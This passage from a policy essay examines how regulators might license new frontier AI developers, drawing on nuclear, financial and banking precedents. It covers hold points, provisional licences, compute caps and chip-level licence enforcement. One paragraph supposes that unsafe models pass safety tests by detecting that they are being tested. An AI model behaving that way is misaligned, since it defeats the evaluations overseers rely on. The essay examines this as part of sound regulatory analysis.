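The start-up would probably run out of money first. In the example given earlier, it has $700 million a year to spend and no revenue. If its costs continued while it waited, each three-month review would cost $175 million, and six would cost $1.05 billion, more than its annual budget. The same delay does less harm to an established developer, which can use its chips for other projects and pay its staff from sales. A rule that looks neutral can therefore block new developers from entering the market.

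Nuclear practice suggests that reviews can overlap. Ontario Power Generation asked to load fuel into Darlington's Unit 3 in November 2022 and had the reactor back in service about eight months later, in July 2023. Four successive waits of 78 days, the interval at Bruce, would have taken more than ten months, even without the work between them. The agreed schedule presumably allowed staff to review one stage's documents while the company worked on the next. With a single mid-run checkpoint, the deadlines in the AI sequence add up to about 200 days, 60 of which would pass before the chips were ready. Each further checkpoint would add at most a week.

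Short deadlines only help if the regulator has enough staff to meet them. ONR reserves the right to schedule applications around its other work because its staff are limited. An AI regulator would be hiring from the same small pool of people as the companies. If it could also decide when an application counts as complete, it could delay that decision and keep applicants waiting without missing a deadline. Newcomers would be better protected if the deadline ran from the day they filed and stopped running only if the regulator named the missing document.

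Lax approval is harder to see, because a checkpoint passed on weak tests looks like one passed on strong tests. Suppose a regulator thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a new model is safe enough for the next step. The test it uses passes 95 per cent of safe models but also 60 per cent of unsafe ones, perhaps because they detect that they are being tested. If the model passes, then by Bayes' rule the probability that it is safe rises only to 0.76/(0.76 + 0.12), or about 86 per cent. A better test that passed only 10 per cent of unsafe models would have raised it to about 97 per cent.

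In the earlier example of a restricted licence, a wrong approval did ten times as much harm as a right one did good, so the regulator needed to be about 91 per cent confident before approving. Only the better test meets that threshold and justifies a release. Repeating the weak test would add little evidence, since an unsafe model that has passed once by recognising the test will probably do so again.

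The regulator can make the next step smaller instead of refusing every newcomer until the tests improve, which would block entry for years. For example, it could allow 20 staff to use the model instead of 2,000, just as a reactor pauses at 1 per cent of full power before going to 35 per cent. If the smaller step reduced the ratio of harm to benefit from ten to five, the required confidence would fall to 5/6, or about 83 per cent, and the weak pass would be enough.

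## How long should a provisional licence last, and what ends it?

A provisional licence puts an end date on a company's whole permission to operate, whereas a hold point pauses one project until the evidence is good enough. The company has to qualify again when the licence ends, even if nothing has gone wrong. The British government is creating such a licence for financial start-ups, and its plans cover most of the choices an AI regulator would face.

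### Britain's provisional financial licence

Many financial firms in Britain need authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). To get it, a firm must meet the *threshold conditions*, which are minimum legal standards for its money, its other resources and the fitness of the people who run it. The firm must meet them on the day of the decision and indefinitely afterwards. Start-ups struggle to raise money and hire good staff without permission to trade, but they need both to get that permission.

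HM Treasury's *Creating a Provisional Licences Authorisation Regime* (2025) proposes shortening the period over which the FCA applies the test. An applicant would have to show only that it can meet the conditions for the length of the provisional licence, up to 18 months. During that time it could recruit senior managers, build its systems and raise the rest of its capital. Much of the paperwork for full authorisation could also wait.

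Suppose a start-up has £3 million and spends £150,000 a month. Its money will last 20 months, which may be too short for full authorisation but is enough for an 18-month licence. But the Treasury also expects applicants to show they could close in an orderly way. If closing would cost £400,000, the firm needs £2.7 million to trade for 18 months and £3.1 million in total, so it is £100,000 short.

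In return for the easier test, the firm accepts limits. The FCA may cap the volume or value of its business and bar it from contracts that would outlast the licence. The FCA would also watch the firm more closely than a similar firm with full authorisation, and would have all its usual enforcement powers. A firm that had not won full authorisation by the end of the licence would lose its permission, stop its regulated business and wind down any live products. It would get an extension only if it had applied for full authorisation in good time, had answered the FCA's requests and was still waiting for a decision.

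The Treasury excludes banks and insurers, which have their own start-up schemes. It will probably also exclude products whose harms may appear only after the provisional licence has ended, such as pensions advice, and activities being regulated for the first time, as frontier AI development would be. The Treasury doesn't explain this last exclusion, but there is a good reason to take it seriously. FCA applicants know what full authorisation requires because the FCA has been granting it for years. A provisional AI licence would be of little use until the regulator had published the requirements for a full one.

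The government introduced the Financial Services and Markets Bill in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, but it is not yet in force. It has passed the Lords and was in committee in the House of Commons on 27 November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026). As introduced, the Bill allowed provisional licences of up to two years, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27* (2026). That is six months longer than the Treasury had planned, perhaps to leave room for late decisions. The Bill would also cut the FCA's deadline for deciding a complete application from six months to four, so a firm that applied at month 18 would have its answer by month 22.

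Much of the detail will come later. The FCA would write rules on which activities qualify, and the Treasury could fill in other parts by regulation (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Delivering The Leeds Reforms (And More)*, 2026). The scheme's design is worked out, but there are no results yet because no firm has held one of these licences.

### An early answer without permission to operate

American deposit insurance offers another way to help newcomers. A new bank generally needs both a charter and insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects depositors if the bank fails. In 2026 the agency split its review of insurance applications into two phases. It first gives a group that meets the requirements a contingent authorisation within 120 days of the application. It then grants approval within the next 12 months, once the group has supplied more information and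 completed the main steps in setting up the bank. When the bank is ready to open, the agency confirms that the group has met all the conditions.

The American bank may wait about 16 months to open, and cannot take insured deposits in the meantime. By then, a British firm could have almost completed an 18-month provisional licence and have customers and a track record. But the American founders learn within four months whether their plan is broadly acceptable, before they spend heavily on staff, premises and raising capital, while the British firm may spend that money and still lose its permission.

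An early decision from the regulator would suit AI because developers spend so much before their first model exists. The regulator could examine a new developer's security design, budget, chain of command and choice of senior staff, then issue a contingent authorisation listing what was still missing. The developer could then order chips and hire people with some confidence. The regulator would learn nothing from this about how the company behaves with a dangerous model, so a provisional licence would still have to follow.

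### A clock or a list of milestones

A fixed term is simple and forces both sides to reach a decision, but it can expire before the company has done anything informative. Milestones fix this by tying the end of the provisional period to evidence, such as a completed training run. However, a company that never reaches the last milestone could remain provisional indefinitely.

The start date of a provisional licence matters a lot because AI projects involve delays. A developer with an 18-month licence might wait six months for its chips and then spend four months training its first model. The hold points described earlier could add about 140 days of review after the chips are ready, which would push general release to the middle of the fifteenth month. If the AI regulator needed four months to decide on a full licence, the developer would have to apply at month 14, before it had released anything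 to the public, and the regulator would have almost no record of how it handles customers.

If the 18 months began with the first large training run instead, the same company could release its model in month 9 and have about five months of experience to report at month 14. The licence would also need a final expiry date, perhaps 30 months after the grant, so that a company could not hold it unused indefinitely.

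An absence of accidents during a provisional licence would prove little. If a developer completes three training runs without a serious security failure, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 63 per cent per run, assuming the runs are independent and equally risky. No company will complete enough runs in 18 months to bring that figure down to a reassuring level, so milestones should be based mainly on things that happen often. An inspector can check hundreds of decisions about who may copy the weights, time the response to a dozen unannounced alarms, and compare the incidents a company reported with those in its logs.

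Eighteen months can also cover several generations of models, so a newcomer that qualified with a harmless model could reach a danger threshold well before its licence came up for review. As well as expiring on a set date, the licence should therefore stop covering any model whose capabilities exceed those in the application, unless the regulator agrees to widen it. The developer could carry on with its existing models while it waited for the regulator's decision.

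### What happens when the time runs out

A legislature has to decide what happens if a provisional licence reaches its end date before the regulator has made a decision. If the licence lapses, an overworked regulator can close a sound company by being slow. If it automatically becomes a full licence, an unfit company can get one because of the same delay. The Treasury proposes a third option for firms that applied in good time, which is to continue the provisional licence until the regulator decides.

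Letting a provisional licence continue until the regulator decides on the company's next application is fair to the applicant, but it is also how provisional status becomes permanent. The company can keep operating, so it has little reason to hurry, and the regulator has more urgent cases. Customers also come to rely on the company, which makes it harder for the regulator to refuse the application. American law already lets licences continue in this way as a general rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a licence for a continuing activity doesn't expire while an agency is considering a proper and timely application for a renewal or a new licence.

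A small backlog is enough to cause this. If a regulator can decide four applications a year but receives six, ten companies will be waiting after five years, and the last in the queue will wait two and a half years. If that company applied at month 14 of its 18-month licence, the licence will last nearly four years. An AI regulator would probably start with a queue, because established developers would also need licences on the day the law took effect.

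The company would operate for those extra years even though the regulator had checked only whether its money, staff and security plans were adequate for 18 months, not four years. The Treasury sets no maximum length for its extension. An AI law could allow one extension of six months, keep all the limits in place, and require the company to show again that it has the money and people to last. If the regulator missed the second deadline, a court could order it to decide within weeks.

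The extension also depends on who was late. A regulator that can pause its deadline whenever it wants more information may never formally miss it. UK Parliament's *Fourth Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) contains two proposals to prevent this. Both concern applications to appoint senior managers, but the same rules could apply to licences. Lord Holmes of Richmond proposed that regulators could pause an application only once, and would have to make any request for information within 15 working days of receiving the application. Baroness Neville-Rolfe and Lord Altrincham proposed that the FCA could pause the deadline once, and that later requests for information would not pause it again.

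The second approach seems better for AI because a model can show an unexpected ability months into a review, and the regulator must be able to ask about it. But a company could then draw out the review by answering slowly. The law could deny an extension to any applicant that failed to reply within a set time, much as the Treasury would require firms to have complied with the FCA's requests.

The rules must also settle who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. The Treasury puts it on the firm, which must demonstrate that it meets the conditions when it first applies and again when it seeks full authorisation. In the example used earlier, a regulator needed to be 98 per cent sure that a company was fit before giving it an unrestricted licence. Suppose that after 18 months it is 95 per cent sure. If the company bears the burden, its licence lapses, even though 19 out of 20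 companies in that position would be fit. The company would keep operating if the regulator instead had to prove it unfit, because the evidence would not show that.

In the example, a restricted licence needed only 91 per cent confidence, so a regulator that is 95 per cent confident should keep the company under restrictions. The Treasury's scheme does not allow this, because a firm must either win full authorisation or stop. For AI, where the evidence will often be unclear, I expect one further restricted term to be worth the added complexity. A right to unlimited further terms would again let a company hold a provisional licence permanently.

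### Suspension and appeal

Expiry is too slow for an emergency, so the regulator also needs a power to suspend. It should be able to suspend a developer's activities separately, because stopping a training run mainly leaves chips idle, while switching off a model that customers are using can harm people who did nothing wrong. If the fault lies in the security of a training cluster, the regulator could stop the training and leave the existing service running. If someone may be stealing the weights, it might have to shut down the whole system within the hour.

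A short suspension can put a company with one product out of business. Anthropic had the money to survive its 18 days offline in June 2026, but a start-up might lose most of its customers in that time. An independent judge should therefore review a suspension within days. If the judge finds the regulator had no good reason for it, the licence should be extended by the number of days lost.

The British Bill's rules on senior managers make a useful distinction about appeals. A firm that asks for a conditional or time-limited approval and receives exactly that loses the formal notices and the right to go to a tribunal, as Simmons & Simmons explains. If the regulator refuses or imposes different conditions, the firm keeps its full protections. Under the same approach, an AI developer that had requested an 18-month licence could not appeal against the end date, but could appeal against the refusal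 of a full licence or against tighter limits than it had accepted.

If the company could operate normally during an appeal, even a hopeless case would give it another year. If it had to close, it might win the appeal after its staff had left. A workable compromise would let it serve existing customers with existing models, under the old limits, but not start any new training. The tribunal would also need a deadline, perhaps 60 days.

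### Which AI harms appear too late

The Treasury's exclusion of late harms is probably the most awkward part of its design to apply to AI. A bad pension recommendation may do no visible damage for 20 years, so an 18-month trial is a poor test of the adviser. Some harms from AI appear quickly, but others appear late, as with pensions. The table applies the Treasury's test to several of them, and the last column is extrapolation.

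| Possible harm | When it may come to light | Could a provisional licence cover the activity? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers use a hosted model for fraud | Days to months, if the company monitors use | Yes, with identified customers and good logs |
| The model leaves security holes in customers' software | Months or years, even after the company withdraws the model | Only if people review the code, and outside critical systems |
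| A thief copies the weights | Possibly never | Only with full security from the first day |
| A user learns how to make a weapon | Possibly years later | Only with the safeguards required for a full licence |
| A flawed model passes its flaws to a successor | Once the successor is in use | Not without separate permission for AI research |
| The company publishes the weights of a dangerous model | At any later time, with no means of recall | No |

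A strict reading of the test would rule out a provisional licence for any dangerous model, because every such model has weights that somebody could steal. That would block every newcomer at the frontier, however careful. A more practical reading is that the licence should exclude activities whose harms appear late where possible, and hold the company to the full standard where the harm can't be separated from the licensed activity.

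This changes the Treasury's bargain considerably. A new payments firm can reasonably start with enough capital for 18 months and raise more later, but a new AI developer would have to protect its weights properly from the beginning, because a stolen model remains dangerous after the licence expires. The developer could postpone its growth plans and some of its paperwork and hiring, but a provisional licence would still save it less than it saves a financial start-up.

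### Winding down an AI developer

A licence should separate permission to train and sell models from the duty to secure those the developer has already made, and that duty should continue after the permission ends. A failed payments firm returns its customers' money and closes, but an AI developer that loses its licence still has a model that is just as dangerous as before. If the duty ended with the permission, the regulator would lose its authority over the weights just as the company began dismissing its security staff.

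When a provisional licence expires, the first task would be to find every copy of the model. A developer may have hundreds of saved checkpoints, as well as backups, specialised versions and smaller models trained on the main model's answers. Cloud providers may hold some copies. An inventory started after expiry will probably miss some, so the developer would have to keep one throughout the licence and let inspectors check it.

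The weights then need a new custodian or verified deletion. Deletion is the safest outcome if nobody needs them again, but it destroys evidence about harms that may appear later. A government laboratory could keep a sealed, offline copy with the training records and logs. Another developer could buy the model if its own licence covered a model that capable. The original licence should include this condition of sale from the start, because the weights may be a bankrupt company's most valuable asset and its creditors will want to sell to the highest bidder.

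Customers need time as well. A business that has built its software around one model must test everything again if it switches, because the new model will respond differently. For AI, the British ban on business that outlasts the licence would mean short contracts, a right for customers to take their data with them, and a warning that the service may end. If the model itself is safe, the regulator could let the service continue for 90 days after the licence expires. It could also bar provisional licence holders from work where a sudden stop would endanger people, such as running a hospital's emergency systems.

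No such plan can work once a model's weights are published, because the company cannot recall them. A provisional licence should therefore forbid publishing the weights of any model near a danger threshold. This would weaken competition, because giving a model away is one of the few ways an unknown company can quickly win users. Developers of weaker models could still give them away.

Winding down needs money that the company cannot spend on something else first. The start-up from the earlier examples spends $700 million a year. If a skeleton staff could guard the weights and support customers for a tenth of normal costs, six months of winding down would cost $35 million. The regulator could require the company to place that sum with a trustee before its first large training run. The deposit would be 5 per cent of the company's annual budget, which is unlikely to keep out a serious applicant.

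### Investors, and regulators who cannot say no

A licence that may lapse can block entry even if the regulator never refuses anyone, because the risk of a lapse can deter investors. Suppose a new developer needs $1 billion, and the business would be worth $1.5 billion on average with a full licence and nothing without one. If investors put the chance of a full licence at 60 per cent, the expected value is $900 million, so they would not invest. They would invest only if they put the chance above two-thirds.

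If the company could settle the licensing question after spending the first $100 million, investors would lose that sum in 40 per cent of cases. In the other 60 per cent, they would put in the remaining $900 million for a business worth $1.5 billion. Their expected profit would be $260 million, compared with an expected loss of $100 million if they had to invest the full amount before getting an answer. The regulator would be equally strict in both cases. A contingent authorisation could not remove all the uncertainty, since much of it concerns how the company will behave later, but removing half of it early might be enough.

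HM Treasury expects its licence to help firms raise funds by letting them prove that their idea works. That is plausible in finance, where these firms would otherwise have to wait to enter the market. In most countries, AI developers can already train and release models without a licence. A provisional licence would add a risk that their investors do not face today, and it would look attractive only compared with a full licence that the developers could not yet obtain.

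Regulators are more likely to be lax about approval as a provisional licence nears its end date. By then the company has employees, customers and perhaps political allies, and a refusal would do visible damage while the harm it prevents remains hypothetical. Capping the company's growth would make a refusal easier to carry out. It would also help if officials who did not grant the original licence made the final decision.

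A company that expects to be refused may behave worse in its last months, since it has less to lose by rushing out a model or neglecting its security. The regulator could reduce this risk by deciding well before the end date and inspecting more often until the company has closed. It must also watch for the same people returning under another name. The Treasury reserves its scheme for firms without existing authorisation, a condition that a newly registered company would meet. An AI regulator should count time from the first licence linked to the same owners, managers or model weights, so that founding another company would not restart the 18 months.

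## Can a licence limit how much computing power a new developer uses?

A licence could limit the size of a newcomer's models by limiting the computing power used to build them. Similarly, the European Union's A2 motorcycle licence, which riders can get before the full one, covers machines of up to 35 kilowatts. It also excludes any machine derived from one with more than double its power, presumably because an owner could undo the change. AI regulators would face the same difficulty with a newcomer that started from someone else's larger model.

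### What a licence could cap

Engineers calculate the computing power used in a training run by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each can do per second, the running time in seconds, and the *utilisation*, which is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the developer achieves. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and it achieves 40 per cent utilisation. Together the chips do 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second, so they reach 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At the same utilisation, 100,000 chips would take just under three days.

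The total can also be calculated from the model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) for each token (a fragment of text). Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The research institute Epoch AI lists the same figure. If a regulator had both calculations, a large gap between them might mean that the chips had done work the developer hadn't reported.

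The simplest limit is a cap on the computing power used in a single training run. This restricts the size of each model but doesn't count experiments and abandoned runs, which can use more computing power than the final run. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that GPT-5 probably took more computing power to develop in total. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

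A yearly cap on computing power would cover the experiments, although a company could save its whole allowance for one big run. The company would also have to divide that allowance between safety work and its other work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said that much of the computing power for GPT-6 Astra went into safety and alignment, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The regulator could exempt tests by outside evaluators from the cap. This exemption would be harder to abuse than one for anything the company labelled as safety.

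Capping the size of the cluster limits how fast a company can train. The 10,000 chips above could do at most 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. Inspectors can count chips more easily than operations, but a developer can spread one run over several sites, as Epoch AI points out in its work on the length of training runs. The cap would therefore have to cover all the chips the company owns or rents. It would also have to be set in operations per second, because newer chips are faster, and specify the precision of the arithmetic, because the same chip does many more operations per second when it works with shorter numbers.

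### The lines in existing proposals

Most proposals use computing power to decide when a company needs permission, but don't limit how much it can use. ControlAI's proposal, for example, sets the threshold for a training licence at 10^25 FLOP. Its regulator could also act against smaller models with prohibited abilities, such as improving other AI systems.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that developers first notify the government of training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and later submit risk assessments too. They might eventually need approval for each run. A government could stop a company that refused oversight from accumulating advanced chips. Some writers on AI safety want a higher threshold to serve as a ceiling, which nobody could exceed without exceptional approval. The ceiling would rise slightly every day and drop when researchers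 found more efficient methods. None of these schemes sets a separate limit for new developers.

These lines are now well below the frontier. Companies rarely publish their totals, so the figures for 2026 are estimates. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest model of 2026, which he thinks is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. Epoch AI's research overview still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

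A newcomer limited to 10^25 FLOP could use about 1 per cent of the computing power used to train Astra, and less than half of what GPT-4 used in 2023. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would allow about a tenth of Astra's total. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips and plans to have 400,000. If each of the 400,000 sustained 10^15 useful operations a second, together they could repeat a 10^27 FLOP run in 29 days.

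Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed the 10^26 FLOP threshold by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. If each needed approval, the regulator would have little time left for new developers.

### How a fixed cap loosens

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations, so a developer under a fixed FLOP cap can train better models over time. *Effective compute* is the computing power that would have been needed to get the same result with the methods available when the cap began. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute under a fixed cap grows by a factor of about 5.2 (3^1.5) over 18 months.

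The latest estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is slightly higher, at 3.22 times a year, or 5.8 times over 18 months. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.54 to 6.75 times a year, or 1.9 to 17.5 times over 18 months. This estimate is only indirect evidence about training, because it comes from the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a science test, after an adjustment for cheaper hardware. The paper also cites an earlier study of 231 language models, in which the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months.

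Other estimates of progress are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a common scale. Its central estimate is about six times a year, rising to about nine for frontier models.

| Basis of the estimate | Gain per year | Gain over an 18-month licence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute halves every 8.4 months | 2.7 times | 4.4 times |
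| Price of running open-weight models | 3.22 times | 5.8 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, all models | 6 times | 15 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, frontier models | 9 times | 27 times |

The gains also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that a decade of progress might have made training only 20 times more efficient for models trained with 10^16 FLOP, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for the field. The large gains would apply to a newcomer training at 10^26 FLOP. Progress is also uneven. At the scale of 2023 models, 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If a regulator lowered its cap by a fixed percentage every quarter, the cap could be far too strict for years and then suddenly far too lax.

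A cap of 10^26 FLOP would be about a tenth of the total for Astra, which OpenAI put in its highest danger category for hacking. If efficiency improves by a factor of 3.22 a year, a company working at the cap could match Astra after about two years. If it improves by a factor of six, that would take a little over 15 months, which is within an 18-month provisional licence. To move this quickly, a newcomer would need to know the best methods. Established developers keep many of theirs secret, but the newcomer could hire people who had worked with those methods.

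Training compute for leading language models grows even faster, by about five times a year, or about 11 times in 18 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If that continued, a fixed cap that started at 10 per cent of the largest training run would equal 0.9 per cent of the largest run 18 months later. The newcomer's models would become more dangerous even as its products fell further behind, so the risks of lax approval and blocked entry would both increase.

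### Ways around a cap

A cap that covered only pretraining would leave out reinforcement learning, where generating the model's many attempts at each task can take a great deal of computing power. On a cloud provider's records, this work may look much like serving customers. The cap should therefore include every operation that contributes to the final weights, including those used to generate failed attempts.

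A training cap doesn't cover the computing power used when people run the model. A developer can let the model reason for longer, or have it try a problem a hundred times and keep the best answer. This is getting easier to do. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A cluster cap would limit this, but it would also limit how many customers the company could serve.

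A company can also download an open-weight model and *fine-tune* it, or train it a little further. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A newcomer that spent 10^24 FLOP on fine-tuning would use 1 per cent of a 10^26 FLOP allowance and might end up with a much stronger model than it could have built alone.

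The equivalent of the motorcycle rule would add the original developer's computing power to the newcomer's total, but often only the original developer knows that figure. When Epoch AI tested a method of inferring training compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The rule would also stop a licensed newcomer from modifying a model that anyone else could download and modify. A better rule would probably allow fine-tuning but require a release from a hold point if tests showed that the fine-tuned model was more dangerous than the original.

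*Distillation*, in which a smaller "student" model is trained on answers generated by a stronger one, is harder to count. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token can generate a trillion tokens for 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding this would barely change the student's total, although the text might pass on skills that took 10^27 FLOP to develop. A regulator could require newcomers to disclose which models generated their training data. It would then rely on tests of the student's abilities, because the FLOP total would be a poor guide to them.

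Finally, one company in a group might train a model up to the cap and sell the weights to an affiliate, which would continue training with a fresh allowance. Applying one cap to all companies with the same owner would prevent this, but unrelated companies could make the same deal. The computing power already used to train a model should therefore count towards each new holder's cap.

### Checking how much a company has used

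Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing. With the chips in the earlier example, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which costs $139 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The start-up with $700 million a year could afford that several times over, so the cap would restrict it more than its budget would.

Bills do not show how efficiently a developer used the chips. A developer that raised its utilisation from 40 to 50 per cent would get 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, instead of 10^26, from the same hours. If the licence set the cap in chip-hours for each type of chip, nobody would have to argue about utilisation, and the regulator could assume the best rate that engineers normally achieve when setting the cap. Somebody would still have to add up the records of different providers and separate the hours used for training from those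 used to serve customers.

Belfield suggests sending anonymised usage reports to auditors of the largest data centres. Auditors could also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late answer would suggest that the chip was running something undeclared, without revealing what. Inspectors could then visit and compare the reports with the equipment. These visits would matter most for a company that owns its data centre, since the records would otherwise come only from the company itself.

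Only the billing records exist on any scale today. ControlAI's customer checks and hardware tracking are proposals, as are Belfield's audits. American developers had to report training runs above 10^26 operations under Executive Order 14110 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Chips could eventually enforce a cap themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes *offline licensing*, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence. In one possible version, the regulator would sign a licence for a particular chip and a set number of operations. The chip would check the signature, count its operations with a secure meter, and stop when it reached the limit. A counter that can only move forwards would prevent the owner from reusing an old licence. Encrypted connections between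 chips could also limit how many can work together, which would enforce a cap on cluster size.

This is still a research programme, based on a workshop in August 2024. O'Gara and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including owners who tamper with the chips, leaks of trade secrets, and the long time it takes new features to reach large clusters. A newcomer might be a good first customer because it has no old chips to replace, but it could still rent older ones.

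A licence key would also let officials shut down a company. If keys lasted 30 days, a government could close a developer by not renewing its key, and there would be no order for a court to review. Keys should therefore renew automatically unless the regulator has formally suspended the licence.

### How high to set it

A cap at a tenth of its rivals' computing power would leave a newcomer roughly ten months behind them, and a cap at half would leave it about three months behind. This estimate assumes that the newcomer uses the same methods as its rivals, and that training compute grows fivefold each year and efficiency 3.22-fold, so the effective compute of the largest runs grows about 16-fold.

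Open-weight models are six to seven months behind the frontier, at least in hacking ability. By the same calculation, a new developer capped below about a fifth of the frontier's computing power would have a general-purpose model worse than those its customers could download for free, and few investors would fund that. The cap might hardly affect a company building a specialised model, such as one for translation or weather forecasting.

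The calculation may understate how well a newcomer with unusually good researchers could compete under a fairly tight cap. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. Nesov thinks Chinese developers are short of pretraining compute, yet a Chinese company, Z.ai, built the leading open-weight model. But a highly skilled newcomer would also reach dangerous abilities with less computing power, so the cap would be a weaker safeguard.

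A cap at half the computing power used for the leading models avoids most of the commercial damage but gives little protection. If the leading models can already break into well-defended networks, keeping an insecure newcomer three months behind them does not make it safe. For general-purpose models, there may be no cap that avoids both problems, because once the leading models are dangerous, any cap high enough to permit a competitive product will probably permit a dangerous one.

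### Fixed, relative and rising caps

The regulator must also decide how the cap changes over time. The table compares three designs that start at 10^26 FLOP, when the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP. It assumes that training compute and efficiency keep growing at the rates above. The last column gives each limit in effective compute, relative to the methods in use at the start of the licence.

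| Design | Limit after 18 months | Share of the largest run | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^26 | 0.9% | 5.8 × 10^26 |
| One-tenth of the largest known run | 1.1 × 10^27 | 10% | 6.5 × 10^27 |
| Triples at each passed hold point, one passed | 3 × 10^26 | 2.7% | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| Triples at each passed hold point, two passed | 9 × 10^26 | 8% | 5.2 × 10^27 |

A fixed cap is easy to understand and gives a company certainty when it orders chips. It suits a short licence of perhaps six months, during which efficiency would improve by a factor of about 1.8. Over 18 months, it has both faults described earlier.

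A cap set as a fraction of the largest run keeps the newcomer's commercial position roughly constant. But it rises when rivals train bigger models, regardless of what the newcomer has shown about its own safety. In the example, a company that had passed no hold point could train a model with more than six times Astra's effective compute. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run. Depending on which of the three estimates for 2026 it used, a cap of one tenth would be from 5 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. An average of several leading runs would be steadier, and Epoch AI already tracks the top five models by training compute. Confidential reports from established developers would make the average more accurate, but a newcomer could not check a limit based on them.

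Raising the cap at each passed hold point links a company's growth to evidence about it. A newcomer that passes two hold points in 18 months nearly keeps its place relative to the frontier, while the cap stays the same for one that fails. The main danger is a slow regulator, since every month of delay reduces the company's computing power relative to the frontier. Deadlines for hold points would therefore matter even more here.

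The size of each increase in the cap matters as much as the final limit. If each increase triples the cap, the regulator can examine a model before the company builds a much larger one, but a company that also tripled its efficiency between runs would increase its effective compute ninefold. It would still be more practical to set the cap in FLOP or chip-hours, which inspectors can count, and freeze it whenever a model is more capable than its developer forecast. Capping effective compute directly would mean using small experiments to measure each new method, and these could badly understate the gain because some improvements have much larger effects at scale.

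## Can a licence limit how widely a new developer's models are used?

A regulator could limit who uses a new developer's models, how much and for what, instead of limiting the models' size. Australia tried this approach with new banks from 2018 and abandoned it in 2026.

### Australia's restricted bank licence

Before 2018 Australia was an extreme case of blocked entry. In the previous decade only one company unconnected to an existing bank had obtained a banking licence, according to National Law Review's *Restricted ADI licensing scheme commences*. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, then created a restricted licence for start-ups that lacked the money, staff or systems for a full one. The main limits appear in APRA's *ADIs* (2021):

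- The bank could hold at most A$2 million in protected deposits, the kind the government guarantees, and at most A$250,000 from any one customer.
- APRA did not expect its balance sheet to grow much beyond A$100 million.
- Only staff, their families and friends, and others with a personal connection to the bank could open new deposit accounts.
- After two years at most, the company had to obtain a full licence or leave banking.

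The bank also needed at least A$4 million in capital, including A$1 million set aside for the cost of closing down. Its liquid assets had to exceed its protected deposits by at least A$1 million, so it could repay all its depositors at short notice. In return, APRA relaxed some other rules. For example, the board needed two independent directors instead of a majority.

APRA (2021) said it could make these concessions because the deposits would be fairly easy to return if the bank failed. During its consultation, one respondent asked for a limit of A$5 million, and another complained that A$2 million from friends and family was too little to test the market. APRA refused to raise the limit because it wanted the bank to show that it was ready to operate, and a few real customers were enough for that.

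### Xinja's full licence

Xinja, an app-based bank founded in 2017, received a restricted licence from APRA in December 2018 and a full one in September 2019. It launched a savings account in January 2020 and took A$100 million in three weeks, according to the business news site SmartCompany. That was 50 times the total its restricted licence had allowed. Xinja paid high interest on these deposits but never managed to launch the loans that would have covered the cost, according to iTMunch's *Neobank Xinja closes shop amidst COVID-19; returns banking license* (2020). In March 2020 it announced a A$433 million investment from a Dubai company, but the deal did not go through that year.

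Xinja decided to stop operating as a bank in December 2020, when it had 37,884 customers and more than A$252 million in deposits, according to APRA's *Xinja Bank return of deposits completed* (2021). Customers moved nearly all of the money to other banks within about a month, and Xinja transferred the last 4,176 accounts, which held a total of A$65,809, to National Australia Bank. It was the first Australian bank to return its deposits in this way.

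Depositors got their money back, so this lax approval did limited harm. But the restricted phase had given APRA little evidence about the business it was approving. Xinja had not shown that it could earn money by lending, yet the full licence removed every restriction at once.

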